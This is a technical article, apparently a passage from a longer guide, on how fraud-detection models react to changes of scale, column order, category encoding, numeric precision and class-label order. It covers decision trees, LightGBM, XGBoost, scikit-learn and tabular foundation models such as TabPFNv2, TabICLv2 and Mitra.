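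### Where the proof stops

When a new payment's amount lies between two neighbouring training values, its side of the split depends on where the program puts the threshold t. Quinlan describes candidate thresholds halfway between neighbouring values. If these are $10 and $100, the threshold is $55. After taking logarithms, the halfway point is (ln 10 + ln 100)/2 ≈ 3.45, which corresponds to about $31.60. A $40 payment therefore moves from the low side to the high side, and its decision can change even though the tree has the same shape and classifies every training row as before.

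Changing the unit of payment doesn't change which payments fall on each side of a tree's split. If the split is halfway between neighbouring payments of $10 and $100, the threshold is $55. In cents, the neighbours are 1,000 and 10,000 and the midpoint is 5,500, which is still $55. More generally, rescaling every value x to ax + b moves a midpoint m to am + b. Apart from rounding, a retrained tree therefore gives the same predictions for new payments as well as for the training data.

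Galili and Meilijson (2016), in *Splitting matters*, trace the broad claim of invariance through several textbooks and contrast it with the narrower wording of the original book on CART, a classic tree method. They illustrate the problem with a tree trained on the values 1, 2 and 10, where the class changes between 2 and 10. The midpoint is 6, but after squaring, it is 52, which corresponds to about 7.2. A new value of 7 changes sides. (Their own text uses 8, which is above both thresholds and stays where it was.)

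Placing the threshold at either the lower or the upper neighbour avoids the problem, because a monotone change then moves the threshold together with the data. In a 2016 survey of packages for the statistics language R, Galili and Meilijson found that rpart, randomForest and others used the midpoint; xgboost, ranger and C50 used the lower neighbour; and evtree used the upper neighbour. A package's rule can change between versions, so anyone relying on this property has to check the version in use. In July 2026, scikit-learn, a popular Python library, used the midpoint.

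Splitting at the lower neighbour makes a tree invariant to monotone changes, but can make it less accurate than splitting at the midpoint. Galili and Meilijson studied the error when a tree must locate a single true cut-off from uniformly distributed values. With 10 training values, the lower-neighbour rule misclassified about 9% of new values and the midpoint rule about 4%. With 100, the figures were about 0.9% and 0.4%. Galili and Meilijson recommend the midpoint despite its sensitivity to monotone changes.

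These figures also suggest that a fraud model is most exposed to a change of scale deep in a tree or among very large amounts, where a split may be based on a few rows whose amounts are many dollars apart. Among tens of thousands of ordinary payments, neighbouring amounts may be a cent apart, so hardly any new payment can fall between them.

The proof does not cover extremely randomised trees, which scikit-learn also supports. These trees draw a random threshold between a feature's lowest and highest values instead of searching every division. Suppose the amounts are $5, $10, $100 and $300. A uniform draw has a 31% chance of falling between $10 and $100, but a 56% chance if the amounts are first converted to logarithms. The conversion can therefore put training rows in different groups, even if the random numbers are the same.

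### Bins and rounding

Many boosting programs do not consider every possible threshold. According to LightGBM's *Features*, the library first groups continuous values into discrete bins, which saves time and memory. It can then split only at bin edges.

When a model bins its inputs, the effect of a change of scale depends on how the program sets the bin edges. Bins that each hold the same number of rows contain the same rows after any monotone change, apart from ties, but equal-width bins can group the rows differently. If ten equal-width bins cover amounts from $0 to $1,000, payments of $10 and $90 share a bin and no split can separate them. If the program takes the logarithm of the amounts before binning, the two payments fall into different bins.

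LightGBM can also treat zero specially, using a function in its source code, FindBinWithZeroAsOneBin, that gives zero its own bin. Lightrun's *Enhance binning strategy* reproduces a programmer's report of the effect on an artificial dataset whose label depended only on whether the first feature was above zero. LightGBM placed its threshold at 10⁻³⁵, practically zero, and classified every row correctly, while the pygbm library placed its threshold at −0.262 and classified 90% correctly.

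Multiplying a column by a constant keeps zero where it is, but adding a constant doesn't. A column that holds the difference between a payment and the customer's average has a natural boundary at zero. If someone adds 100 to the column to avoid negative numbers, that boundary moves to 100. LightGBM guarantees a bin edge at zero but not at 100, which can matter when the column has more distinct values than LightGBM has bins.

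Because computers also store numbers with limited precision, shifting a feature's origin can change which splits a tree can make, even though it would not with exact arithmetic. The tree code in scikit-learn stores feature values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits, but the timestamp of the Handbook's first payment, 1,522,540,831, has ten. Near that value, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 128 seconds apart, so every payment in the first minute of 1 April 2018 gets the same stored time. If seconds are counted from the start of that April instead, each payment in that minute keeps its own value.

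Very small values cause a related problem. The same code treats a column as constant if its highest and lowest values differ by no more than 10⁻⁷, and treats neighbouring values as ties if they differ by that little. Suppose a processor expresses each payment as a share of its yearly volume of a trillion dollars, so that a $25,000 payment becomes 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. If no payment is larger, the code treats the column as constant, and the trees cannot use the amount.

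Another user's report, reposted by Lightrun as *Numerical instability with small feature values*, shows how large such effects can be. A scikit-learn model had 28% accuracy on a version of the Iris flower data with very small feature values, which is worse than guessing among the three species. After the features were rescaled to between 0 and 1, accuracy was 92%.

Precision can also change decisions when a bank moves a trained tree to another program. *Float precision at split boundaries*, from the documentation of tidypredict, a package that converts models to database queries, describes thresholds that are set at 32-bit precision during training but compared with 64-bit values in a database. A threshold of 0.1 stored in 32 bits is about 0.10000000149. A fraud share of 0.1 equals this threshold in 32 bits but is slightly below it in 64 bits, so if the test is "less than", the payment takes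 a different branch in the database.

*Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* describes a similar mismatch for ONNX, a file format for exchanging trained models. scikit-learn converts each value to 32 bits before comparing it with the threshold, while ONNX compares two numbers of the same type. Only payments with values on or extremely near a threshold can change sides. Such values are rare for finely measured quantities but less rare for rounded ones, such as shares computed from small counts.

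### What standardising cancels

If an engineer rescales a column to ax + b, with a > 0, and recalculates the mean m and standard deviation s used for standardising, the new mean is am + b and the new standard deviation is as. The standardised value is then

(ax + b − (am + b))/(as) = (x − m)/s,

exactly as before. The nearest-neighbour model, the support vector machine, the penalised regression and the neural network all receive the same numbers whether the raw data are in dollars or cents.

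In the nearest-neighbour example, suppose the standard deviations are $40 for the amount and 6 for the hour. The legitimate payment is at a distance of 10/40 = 0.25 and the fraud at 11/6 = 1.83. In cents, the first distance is 1,000/4,000, which is still 0.25. The decision is now the same in dollars and in cents, though it rests on the assumption that one standard deviation of amount should count as much as one of time.

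A change of scale also cancels out in min-max scaling, which maps the lowest training value to 0 and the highest to 1, and in robust scaling, which uses the median and the distance between the quartiles. This is because rescaling the data rescales these statistics by the same factor.

Standardising does not undo a logarithm, because a logarithm changes the relative spacing between payments. On the original scale, a $100 payment is closer to a $10 payment than to a $500 one, since the gaps are $90 and $400. On a logarithmic scale, it is closer to the $500 payment, which is 5 times as large, than to the $10 payment, which is a tenth as large. Standardising divides both gaps by the same number, so the $500 payment remains closer. Replacing values with their ranks does remove the effect of a logarithm, or of any other change that keeps the values in the same order.

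### Two experiments on fraud data

Experiments that compare scaling methods train a new model for each way of weighting the columns against each other. They are useful for showing which models depend on that weighting, but they do not directly test a switch from dollars to cents, because the usual scalers remove its effect completely.

In *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026) combined five scalers with five models on the European card data. Besides min-max, standard and robust scaling, they used two non-linear scalers: a quantile transform, which relies on ranks, and a power transform, which makes skewed columns more symmetrical. An explainable boosting machine adds up learned curves, one for each feature and some for pairs of features, all built from small boosted trees.

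The study reports the share of frauds caught and the share of alarms that were correct. Both percentages are consistent with a scored set containing 110 frauds, so we can estimate the counts behind them.

| Model | F1 across the five scalers | Frauds caught, of 110 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.663–0.764 | 60–81 | 11–21 |
| Decision tree | 0.664–0.690 | 74–78 | 37–43 |
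| Random forest | 0.819–0.833 | 79–80 | 2–4 |
| XGBoost | 0.839 | 81 | 2 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.851–0.856 | 83 | 1–2 |

Logistic regression caught the fewest frauds with min-max scaling and the most with the quantile transform. The poor result with min-max scaling may be due to the model's penalty. A few extreme values can squeeze the rest of a column into a narrow range, which strengthens the penalty as a small c would. Fazel and colleagues did not test this explanation. In their search, the best "standard" setting for logistic regression had both centring and scaling switched off, so the F1 score of 0.738 listed under "standard" is for unscaled data.

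The study measured overall performance but did not compare decisions on individual payments. Logistic regression flagged about 71 payments after min-max scaling and 102 after the quantile transform, so at least 31 decisions must have changed. XGBoost's totals are identical under every scaler. This fits the theory that scaling does not affect its decisions, but the totals would also match if equal numbers of payments had gained and lost a flag.

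The single decision tree is harder to explain. Switching from min-max to standard scaling changed its results by one caught fraud and six false alarms, although both scalers only shift and stretch each column, which should leave a retrained tree the same. Random tie-breaking or rounding could be responsible, but the study gives only one result per combination, so the difference can't be compared with the variation between repeat runs. *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, which used other data, reports that scaling did not affect single trees at all but that random forests were among the sensitive models, whereas the 2022 comparison found forests almost insensitive. Random differences between training runs may also account for some of this disagreement.

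Fazel and colleagues then searched for the best order in which to apply all five scalers. They tried 25 combinations and kept the one with the highest cross-validated AUC, a measure of how well scores rank frauds above legitimate payments. Much of this search could make no difference in principle, because standardising after min-max scaling gives the same result as standardising alone. They reported the final model's performance from cross-validation and described no separate test set, so the payments used for evaluation may have influenced the choice of scalers. This would make the final figures somewhat too favourable.

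*A Novel Methodology for Evaluating Machine Learning Pipelines* (Santos, 2024), a master's thesis from Lisbon, covered more data but only tree models. It used five fraud datasets, including the European card data and several synthetic ones. For each run, a program randomly chose an option for each of nine steps, such as handling outliers, scaling, adding features and choosing a model. The four models were LightGBM, XGBoost, a decision tree and a random forest, all with default settings. Santos ran 2,052 of the 61,440 possible combinations and used a linear regression to estimate what each option contributed to the result.

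Compared with no scaling, min-max scaling raised the score by 0.0039, standard scaling by 0.0024 and robust scaling by 0.0011. None of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.349, 0.566 and 0.793). Santos attributes this partly to the use of tree models, and the proof above supports that explanation.

The result is weaker evidence than it appears because it uses weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes in proportion to their size. On the full European card data, a model that approves every payment would have a weighted F1 of about 0.997. A perfect model would score only 0.003 higher, a smaller difference than the estimated effect of min-max scaling. A scaler could therefore change many fraud decisions without visibly changing the score.

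Scaling could also affect these pipelines indirectly. About half of them added four principal components after the scaling step. Columns with large numbers dominate principal components, so in those runs a change of scale would give even a tree different inputs. The main regression averages over runs with and without these components, so it cannot separate this indirect effect from the direct one.

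Santos calculated the scaling statistics from training data and scored each model on a separate validation set, with one random split per run. The reported scores did not use the test set. But Santos dropped scaling from the simplified pipeline based on the same validation results, and did not check that choice on untouched data or count how many individual payments received a different decision.

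## Checking column order and category codes

### How a trained model finds its inputs

A trained tree typically stores each test as a column position and a threshold, for example "position 0, at most 218.67". The calculation doesn't use feature names. The program may keep them with the model, but only to check or reorder the columns of new data.

A plain array, such as one from the Python library NumPy, holds only values, while a table such as a pandas DataFrame also holds a name for each column. If new data arrive in a named table with the columns in a different order, a program can reorder them by name, reject the data, or ignore the names and read the values by position.

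*LightGBM predict on Pandas DataFrame* (Płoński, 2025) showed that LightGBM 4.6.0 ignores column names by default when predicting. Płoński generated 1,000 rows with three columns, feature1 to feature3, drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution. The target was 3 × feature1 − 2 × feature2 plus noise, so feature3 was irrelevant. Płoński trained a model on 800 rows and scored the other 200 twice, once with the columns in their original order and once in reverse.

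LightGBM returned different predictions without raising an error. The first prediction rose from 1.07 to 5.35, and the third from −6.05 to 1.02. The data were artificial, and the task was to predict a number, not to detect fraud. But with a decision threshold of 0, four of the ten predictions that Płoński printed would have led to different decisions.

Reversing three columns leaves the middle one in place, so the model still used feature2 correctly but used the irrelevant feature3 in place of feature1. For a model that had learned the formula perfectly, this mistake would raise the mean squared error from 1 to 19, which is worse than the error of 14 from predicting 0 for every row.

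When Płoński repeated the test with a scikit-learn random forest, it raised an error because the reversed column names didn't match the training order. LightGBM has a similar check, `validate_features`, which is off by default. When it was turned on, LightGBM stopped and reported that it had found feature3 where it expected feature1. Płoński recommends using both this check and the model's stored list of column names, to put the columns back in order before scoring.

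In June 2026, validate_features was still off by default in LightGBM's source code. The option works only for pandas tables, not Arrow tables, although LightGBM accepts both and both have column names.

*How to Ensure Consistent LightGBM Predictions in Production*, a developer's account of a model for used-car prices, describes the same fault in a live system. The predictions were wildly wrong, and exporting the model again did not help. The cause was column order, which was hard to find because the exported file was binary. LightGBM's text format lists the model's thirteen feature names in order. The developer fixed the problem by rearranging the live data with the pandas function `reindex`, which fills a column with missing values if it can't find the name. A renamed column can therefore lose all its values without an error. Selecting the columns by name, as Płoński does, raises an error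 in that case.

### What four libraries do by default

The table below compares LightGBM and scikit-learn with XGBoost and CatBoost, another library for boosted trees. Besides the sources above, it draws on XGBoost's *Python API Reference* and *R/xgb.Booster.R* (for the R version), and CatBoost's *predict*.

| Library | Named table in a new column order | Bare array |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, Python | Uses positions; error only if validate_features is on | Uses positions |
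| XGBoost, Python | Error, because the name check is on by default | Uses positions |
| XGBoost, R | Uses positions; tries to reorder if validate_features is on | Uses positions |
| CatBoost, Python | Can match by name if the training data had names | Uses positions |
| scikit-learn | Error if all column names are text | Uses positions; warning if the training data had names |

XGBoost's column check is on by default in Python but off in R, so a team that trains in Python and scores in R can lose it without changing any setting. The R documentation also advises users to turn the check off where speed matters, because it can slow down predictions. Card payments need fast scores, so a fraud team that follows this advice has to check the column order another way, for example by comparing column names whenever a new model or data feed goes live.

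Saving a model can also discard its column names. XGBoost keeps them only in its JSON and UBJSON formats. Scikit-learn can check column names only if they are all text. The default column names in a pandas table made from an array are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so scikit-learn doesn't check them.

Scikit-learn's response to inconsistent column names also depends on the version. According to DevClass' *Scikit-learn celebrates the big 1.0 with keyword arguments and online one-class SVMs*, version 1.0 only warned about them. The version in Płoński's test stopped with an error. A user's question reposted in DepScope's *SKLearn warning "valid feature names" in version 1.0* shows the warning that appears when someone trains a model on a table with column names and then scores values without them. A live system would keep scoring after such a warning, so the problem could go unnoticed if nobody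 monitored the warnings.

Engineers may also remove column names to get rid of an error. Deeploy's *XGBoost complains about feature names*, a help page for model-hosting software, describes live requests that fail because the model was trained with column names and the request has none. One of its two solutions is to convert the training table to an array without names. The requests then succeed, but the model can no longer detect a change in column order.

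Matching by name also fails if the names are wrong. CatBoost's *set_feature_names* describes how to attach names to a trained model, and the list must follow the dataset's column order. If an engineer enters two names the wrong way round, matching by name swaps columns that were in the right place. A program that writes a fixed header above reordered values also produces a mislabelled table that passes every name check.

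Selecting columns by name in the preparation step avoids some of these problems. The Python machine-learning library fklearn requires a list of feature names for each model. scikit-learn's ColumnTransformer, which applies different preparation steps to different columns, can also select columns by name. However, if the user assigns a step to all remaining columns, scikit-learn requires the same column order in training and scoring.

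### Reordering the columns and retraining

Reordering the columns should be harmless if the team also retrains the model on the new order, but some decisions can still change.

One reason column order can change a tree's predictions is that two splits can be equally good. Imagine a training set with four frauds, all at night and abroad, and four legitimate payments, all by day and at home. Either the night flag or the abroad flag separates them perfectly. A program that goes through the columns in order and keeps the first of several equally good splits will use whichever flag comes first. The model will then block a new payment made at night but at home if the night flag comes first, and approve it if the abroad flag does.

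Columns are unlikely to tie for the best split at the top of a tree trained on thousands of frauds, but near the bottom a split may involve only a few payments. In a group of four payments with one fraud, a column of distinct random values can isolate the fraud with one cut if the fraud has the highest or lowest value. This happens half the time, so among fifteen irrelevant columns, seven or eight would tie on average. Requiring a minimum number of training rows in each leaf makes these ties rarer, and LightGBM's default minimum is 20.

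Columns with overlapping information can split a group of payments equally well, whatever the group's size. If a bank's records begin on 1 April, a customer's seven-day and thirty-day average amounts are identical for every payment in the first week. A tree trained on that week can use either column with the same result. Once the two averages diverge, the tree's decisions depend on which column came first in training.

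Random column sampling has a similar effect. In LightGBM, colsample_bytree sets the share of columns available to each tree. The default of 1.0 includes them all, but at 0.8 a tree with five possible columns uses only four. With a fixed random seed, the program leaves out the same position in every run, but reordering can put a different feature there. If the first tree leaves out position 2, it may exclude the hour column before the reordering and the merchant type column afterwards.

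In a neural network, a fixed random seed gives each input position the same starting weights in every run. Reordering the columns may therefore give the amount column the starting weights that the hour column had before, and the retrained network may classify some payments differently.

A tester should compare the share of decisions that change after reordering the columns with the share that change when the model is retrained on unchanged data with several different seeds. With a single fixed seed, retraining on unchanged data may produce exactly the same model and change no decisions. Column order would then seem to have caused every change after reordering, even if a new seed would have changed just as many decisions.

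Logistic regression in its usual form has none of these sources of randomness, but reordering the columns can still change the last digit of a score because computers round after each addition. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them in reverse order gives 0.6. This difference can change a decision only if the score is practically equal to the threshold.

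A much larger error can occur if the training program refers to columns by position. LightGBM's categorical_feature setting lists the columns that contain categories, and LightGBM interprets whole numbers in the list as positions. Suppose the list contains only 2, and the columns at positions 0, 1 and 2 are amount, hour and merchant type. If the team reverses the columns, LightGBM treats the amount as a category. It rounds the values towards zero, so $9.01 and $9.99 become the same category. It also treats refunds recorded as negative amounts as missing. Retraining does not correct this error, but listing the column by name avoids it.

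### When category codes change

A category code can have the wrong meaning even when its column is in the right place. Suppose a bank numbers three merchant types alphabetically and trains a model to flag payments with code 1, which stands for jewellery shops, because they have had many frauds. If the bank then adds fuel and renumbers the list alphabetically, jewellery becomes code 2, but the old model still flags code 1.

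| Merchant type | Old code | New code | Meaning of the new code in the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | None | 0 | Grocery |
| Grocery | 0 | 1 | Jewellery |
| Jewellery | 1 | 2 | Travel |
| Travel | 2 | 3 | None |

In a set of 10,000 payments, with 6,000 for groceries and 100 for jewellery, the rule would have flagged the 100 jewellery payments before the codes changed and would flag the 6,000 grocery payments afterwards. Giving fuel the unused code 3 would have left the existing codes unchanged.

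Codes can shift even if nobody adds a merchant type. XGBoost's *Categorical Data* gives an example in R, where categories a, b and c have codes 1, 2 and 3 in the training data. A later batch contains only a and c, and R gives them codes 1 and 2, so the model treats every c as b. In the bank's case, if an overnight batch had no jewellery purchases, travel would get jewellery's code. The problem is worse for live payments scored one at a time. If the program builds a new code table from each payment, every merchant type gets the first code, and the model treats every payment as a grocery purchase.

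The solution is to store the code table from training and use it for all later data. R-bloggers' *Encoding categorical variables* calls failing to do this a common mistake among R users. XGBoost's demonstration program *cat_pipeline.py* keeps the table in an encoder that the user can save with the model.

According to XGBoost's *3.1.0 (2025 Sep 22)* (2025), the library can now save the categories in the trained model and recode new data to match. This works for Python data frames, but version 3.1 did not support it in R. The data types must match exactly, so XGBoost raises an error if the training categories are unsigned integers and the new ones are signed. A merchant type that did not occur in training has no stored code, and the XGBoost project recommends retraining as the best solution.

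### Four ways to encode a category

Anyone choosing an encoding needs to know what it assumes about the order of categories and how it handles a new category. A changed spelling has the same effect as a new category. If a supplier switches from "jewellery" to "jewelry", the code table has no entry for the new spelling unless someone maps it to the old one.

| Encoding | Assumption about order | Unseen or respelled category |
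|---|---|---|
| Whole-number code | Codes form a scale, if the model treats them as numbers | Error, or a reserved "unknown" code |
| One 0/1 column per category | None | Error, or zeros in every column |
| Hashing | None, if each group has its own column | Falls into a group, perhaps with a known category |
| Past fraud rate | Higher numbers mean more past fraud | Default value, often the overall rate |

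Whole-number codes suit categories with a natural order. NVIDIA's *Categorical Features in XGBoost Without Manual Encoding* gives the example of school grades, and uses colours to illustrate categories that need separate columns. If grocery, jewellery and travel are coded as 0, 1 and 2, and a logistic regression uses those codes as ordinary numbers, the effect of jewellery must lie halfway between the other two.

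Some tree programs avoid this assumption by treating the codes as labels. XGBoost, for example, can test whether a code equals a particular category or belongs to a set of categories, rather than whether it is below a threshold. There are 524,287 ways to divide 20 merchant types into two groups, compared with 19 ways to cut a list of them in numerical order. XGBoost sorts the types by their estimated effect on the prediction and considers only cuts in that order, rather than trying every division. Renumbering the types before retraining should therefore make no difference, except when types tie. A model that is not retrained still needs the original code table.

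With one column per category, the model does not have to assume that the categories have an order, but the columns must be in the same order as in training. If a model was trained on columns for grocery, jewellery and travel, and the bank adds fuel as the first column, the model may stop because it receives four columns instead of three. If the bank also removes travel in the same update, there are still three columns, and a program that uses positions reads fuel as grocery, grocery as jewellery and jewellery as travel.

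Galaxy's *Encoding Categorical Variables for XGBoost*, a software vendor's glossary page, recommends a setting that puts zeros in all the category columns when a category is unseen. This prevents an error but may hide a risk. Suppose a logistic regression has a constant of −4 and a weight of 2.5 for "jewellery", and all other inputs are zero. A payment labelled "jewellery" has a fraud probability of about 18%, whereas one with the unseen spelling "jewelry" has a probability of 1.8%. If the model leaves out the column for a baseline category, such as grocery, all zeros also represent that category, so an unknown merchant type could be treated as grocery.

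Hashing uses a fixed formula to assign each category name to one of a limited number of groups. It needs no code table and also assigns new names to groups. With 300 known merchant types and 1,024 groups, a new type has about a 25% chance of sharing a group with at least one known type, assuming the formula spreads names evenly. "Jewelry" would almost certainly land in a different group from "jewellery", so the model would not link it to past frauds recorded under "jewellery". The formula must also be the same in training and live scoring. Python's built-in hash function gives text different values each time the program starts unless someone fixes its seed.

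The remaining encoding replaces each merchant type with the share of its past payments that were fraudulent. As with the terminals in the Fraud Detection Handbook, renumbering the merchant types has no effect. The order of the values is also meaningful, though a high past rate does not guarantee a high future one. But two merchant types with the same rate become indistinguishable, so the encoding fails the recoverability test.

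The rate for a small category can be misleading, since one fraud among two payments gives 50%. A common correction is

(frauds + m × overall rate)/(payments + m),

where m controls how strongly the overall rate counts. If the overall rate is 0.2% and m is 100, the 50% falls to about 1.2%. A new merchant type with no payments gets exactly 0.2%. This is a reasonable starting point for a truly new type, but not for "jewelry" if past payments for "jewellery" had a fraud rate of 3%. Updating the rates every month can also change a fixed model's decisions, because the same merchant type then arrives as a different number.

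Software differs in how visibly it handles an unknown category. In *XGBOOST Predictor node on data with unseen categorical values*, a user of the data-analysis program KNIME reports that scoring stops with the message "Unknown categorical value", which is inconvenient but alerts the user to the problem. XGBoost checks for invalid codes during training but skips the check during prediction to save time. It treats an invalid code as a category that the test did not select, so code 3 for travel can pass through the old model and produce an ordinary-looking score.

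### Why range and type checks miss these faults

A type check confirms that a column contains the expected kind of data, such as numbers, and a range check confirms that the values lie between set limits. Neither would have caught the reversed columns in Płoński's test, because all three columns contained decimal numbers from the same distribution.

The same problem can affect category codes, as the used-car model shows. Its file lists, for each column, the codes that occurred in training. Every interior material code is also in the paint colour list, so a check of the colour column would accept an entire column of interior materials. The reverse mistake would be easier to catch because some colour codes are not in the material list.

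Fraud data contain many pairs of columns that a system could confuse in this way. The weekend and night flags are both 0 or 1. If they are swapped, a payment on Saturday afternoon looks like one on a weekday night, while payments with two equal flags are unaffected. The customer's seven-day and thirty-day average amounts have the same unit and similar values, so even comparing their distributions might reveal little. Payment counts are easier to check, because a customer can't have made more payments in the last seven days than in the last thirty. This rule doesn't apply to averages, since the last week's payments may have been larger or smaller than the month's.

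In the merchant-type example, the new codes for fuel, grocery and jewellery lie within the old range of 0 to 2, so a range check would flag only travel, which has code 3. On a day without travel payments, it would raise no alarm. A check on how often each code occurs would detect that code 1 had risen from 1% of payments to 60%. But it would probably miss a swap between two merchant types with similar numbers of payments, even if one had ten times as much fraud as the other. To detect that swap, the system has to compare the code table itself with the one from training. This comparison belongs in an input contract, a written specification of the data that the model accepts.

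## Checking models that read the table as context

A bank can give a tabular foundation model 1,000 labelled payments and ask it to classify one more. If the bank repeats the request with the amount column moved from first to last in all 1,001 rows, the score can change, because these models either attach position information to each column or read each row as a sequence of text. A check of column names would not detect the reordering, since every value is still under the correct name.

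### How position enters the calculation

Most of these models are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that represents each piece of its input, such as a table cell or part of a word, as a list of numbers called a token. Each layer updates a token by adding a weighted average of other tokens. The weights, known as attention, depend on what the tokens contain. The order of the tokens makes no difference to an average, so it does not affect the model unless the designers add position information.

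Language models need position information because word order carries meaning. Tabular models can need it to distinguish rows that contain the same values in different columns. Suppose a table has three columns of 0/1 flags, all eight combinations are equally likely, and a payment is fraudulent exactly when the first flag is 1. If a network's summary of a new payment leaves out which column each value came from, it contains only the number of flags equal to 1. The network can still classify 000 and 111 correctly. Only one of the three payments with one flag set is fraudulent, so the best rule approves all three and gets two right. Two of the three payments with two flags set are fraudulent, so the best rule blocks all three and again gets two right. That makes six out of eight, and *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* proves that no network of this kind can exceed 75% here. Researchers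 call this failure representation collapse.

A model can avoid collapse and still give the same score under every column order, because reordering also moves the columns in the labelled rows. Wherever the first flag ends up, its column still matches the fraud labels in those rows. A network can therefore use the labels to tell columns apart without a position code.

### Column order in three tabular networks

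In the May 2026 study, four researchers at Morgan Stanley looked for the parts of TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra that make predictions depend on column order. They then removed those parts without retraining the models and measured accuracy on 49 classification tables.

TabPFNv2 reads columns in pairs and gives each pair a learned position code. TabICLv2 uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates a column's representation by an angle that depends on its position. It also groups neighbouring columns, treating the last column as next to the first. Mitra has no position code and applies the same weights to every column. It also gives each row's label its own token from the first layer.

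| Network | What makes order matter | Edit | Column orders that become harmless | Harmless orders of six columns, out of 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Position code; pairing of columns | Set the code's weight matrix to zero, keep its constant term | Swaps within a pair; any order of whole pairs | 48 |
| TabICLv2 | RoPE; grouping in a ring | Remove RoPE | Circular shifts, such as moving the last column to the front | 6 |
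| Mitra | Nothing | None needed | All | 720 |

Neither edit measurably lowered average accuracy, but each handles only some column orders, although the study's closing discussion presents them as a route to exact column invariance. Suppose the columns are amount, average amount, hour, night flag, merchant type and account age. In the edited TabPFNv2, the two amounts can swap places, and the last pair can move to the front, without changing the score. Swapping average amount with hour can still change it, because both columns get a new partner. In the edited TabICLv2, account age can move from last place to first, but reversing all six columns can still change the score because it is not a circular shift. A bank whose supplier might send the columns in any order would still need to restore the original order.

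Without the edits, reordering the columns changed accuracy on a single table by up to 8 percentage points. This is one reason the released models average their predictions over several column orders. Noise between runs can't explain the differences, since repeated runs of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 on identical input agreed to about one part in a million.

The researchers tested Mitra with 20 random column orders on each of 48 tables. Probabilities changed by at most 0.3 percentage points on average, and at least 99.5% of predicted classes stayed the same. The researchers attribute these differences to floating-point rounding. However, the largest change on a table was typically 1 to 3 percentage points. With a threshold as low as the one in Deng's experiments, a change of one percentage point could send a payment to an analyst. Even a model that is invariant by design therefore needs a test at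 the bank's own threshold.

Removing position information is safe only if the network has another way to tell columns apart. The researchers built a table with twelve columns that all had the same distribution. When they removed both RoPE and the ring grouping from TabICLv2, its accuracy on this table fell by 50 points, to no better than always choosing the most common class. The older TabICLv1, which has no ring grouping, lost about 15 points on ordinary tables when they removed RoPE alone, but only 0.8 points when they trained it without RoPE from the start. An engineer who wants to edit a released network therefore has to check that exact version, preferably on a table with several similar 0/1 flags.

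### The order of the two labels

Class labels have an order too. A bank can code legitimate payments as 0 and frauds as 1, or the other way round, and the choice should not affect which payments it blocks. Arbel, Salinas and Hutter (2025), in *EquiTabPFN*, showed that it can affect the first version of TabPFN. Let ŷ(x | X, y) be the list of class probabilities for row x, and let σ be a reordering of the classes. The requirement is

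σ⁻¹(ŷ(x | X, σ(y))) = ŷ(x | X, y).

If we recode the class labels, run the model and map its output back to the original labels, we should get the original probabilities. A model that meets this requirement is equivariant. Reordering the labels reorders its output in the same way, so each class keeps its probability.

Arbel and his co-authors split a model's average error L(f) into two parts:

L(f) = L(f_equi) + E(f).

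Here f_equi is the model that averages the translated predictions over every class order, and E(f) is the equivariance gap, the extra error from depending on that order. Suppose a model gives a legitimate payment a fraud probability of 0.30 under one class order and 0.10 under the other. The squared errors, summed over both classes, are 0.18 and 0.02, which average 0.10. The averaged prediction, 0.20, has an error of 0.08, so the gap is 0.02. The gap would be the same if the payment were fraudulent.

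The gap can't be negative if the loss is convex and every class order is equally likely in the data. Convexity means that the loss of an average prediction never exceeds the average of the losses. The condition on class order suits pretraining on artificial tables, where class numbers mean nothing, but it does not hold at a bank that always codes fraud as 1. If that coding happens to be the better one for a given model, averaging could increase the error. In the example, if the bank's coding gives 0.10 for the legitimate payment, the error would rise from 0.02 to 0.08.

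Arbel and his co-authors propose EquiTabPFN, a network that processes all classes with the same weights, so the order of the classes does not affect its predictions. Its average AUC on 30 real tables was 0.8930, against 0.8907 for TabPFN, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its main advantage is therefore consistency. Averaging an ordinary model's predictions over all class orders gives the same guarantee, but takes 3,628,800 runs for ten classes, compared with two runs when the only classes are fraud and legitimate.

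Mitra's predictions can change when the classes are renumbered, which a test of column order alone would miss. When the Morgan Stanley team renumbered the classes, about 4% of Mitra's predicted classes changed, and the largest change in probability on each table averaged 18 to 20 percentage points.

### Changing the values but keeping their order

A monotone change has little effect on retrained trees. The most severe published test for tabular foundation models is the "rank warp" in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, which replaces each value with its rank in the column, so amounts of $5, $10, $100 and $300 become 1, 2, 3 and 4. The researchers applied it to 24 datasets, with five random splits of each, and compared it with two smoother changes, a cube root and a softened exponential. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals. All three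 networks had an accuracy of about 88% on the unaltered datasets.

| Change of values | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank warp | −8.0 (−15.1 to −2.4) | −10.1 (−18.7 to −3.4) | −0.4 (−1.0 to +0.1) |
| Cube root | −1.1 (−2.5 to +0.1) | −0.3 (−1.4 to +1.2) | −0.3 (−0.8 to 0.0) |
| Softened exponential | −2.2 (−3.7 to −0.8) | −2.3 (−3.9 to −0.8) | −2.5 (−3.8 to −1.2) |

The researchers attribute the large losses to how each network makes predictions. TabICLv2 behaves much like a simple rule that averages the network's internal representations of the labelled rows in each class and picks the class with the nearest average. That rule alone reached 85.4% accuracy on the 49 tables, against 86.4% for the full network. The researchers say the rule depends on the original distances between values, which ranking removes. TabPFNv2 behaves more like a weighted vote among similar labelled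 rows. Mitra first converts each column to quantiles, which give each value's position in the column, and ranks contain nearly the same information.

An estimate of 8 to 10 points is too high for the loss from taking logarithms of amounts. The rank warp also breaks ties by row number, so equal values become unequal. In a night flag with 600 zeros and 200 ones, the zeros become 1 to 600 and the ones 601 to 800. An ordinary monotone change keeps equal values equal. But Mitra lost almost nothing on data with the same broken ties, so they probably do not explain the whole loss in the other two networks.

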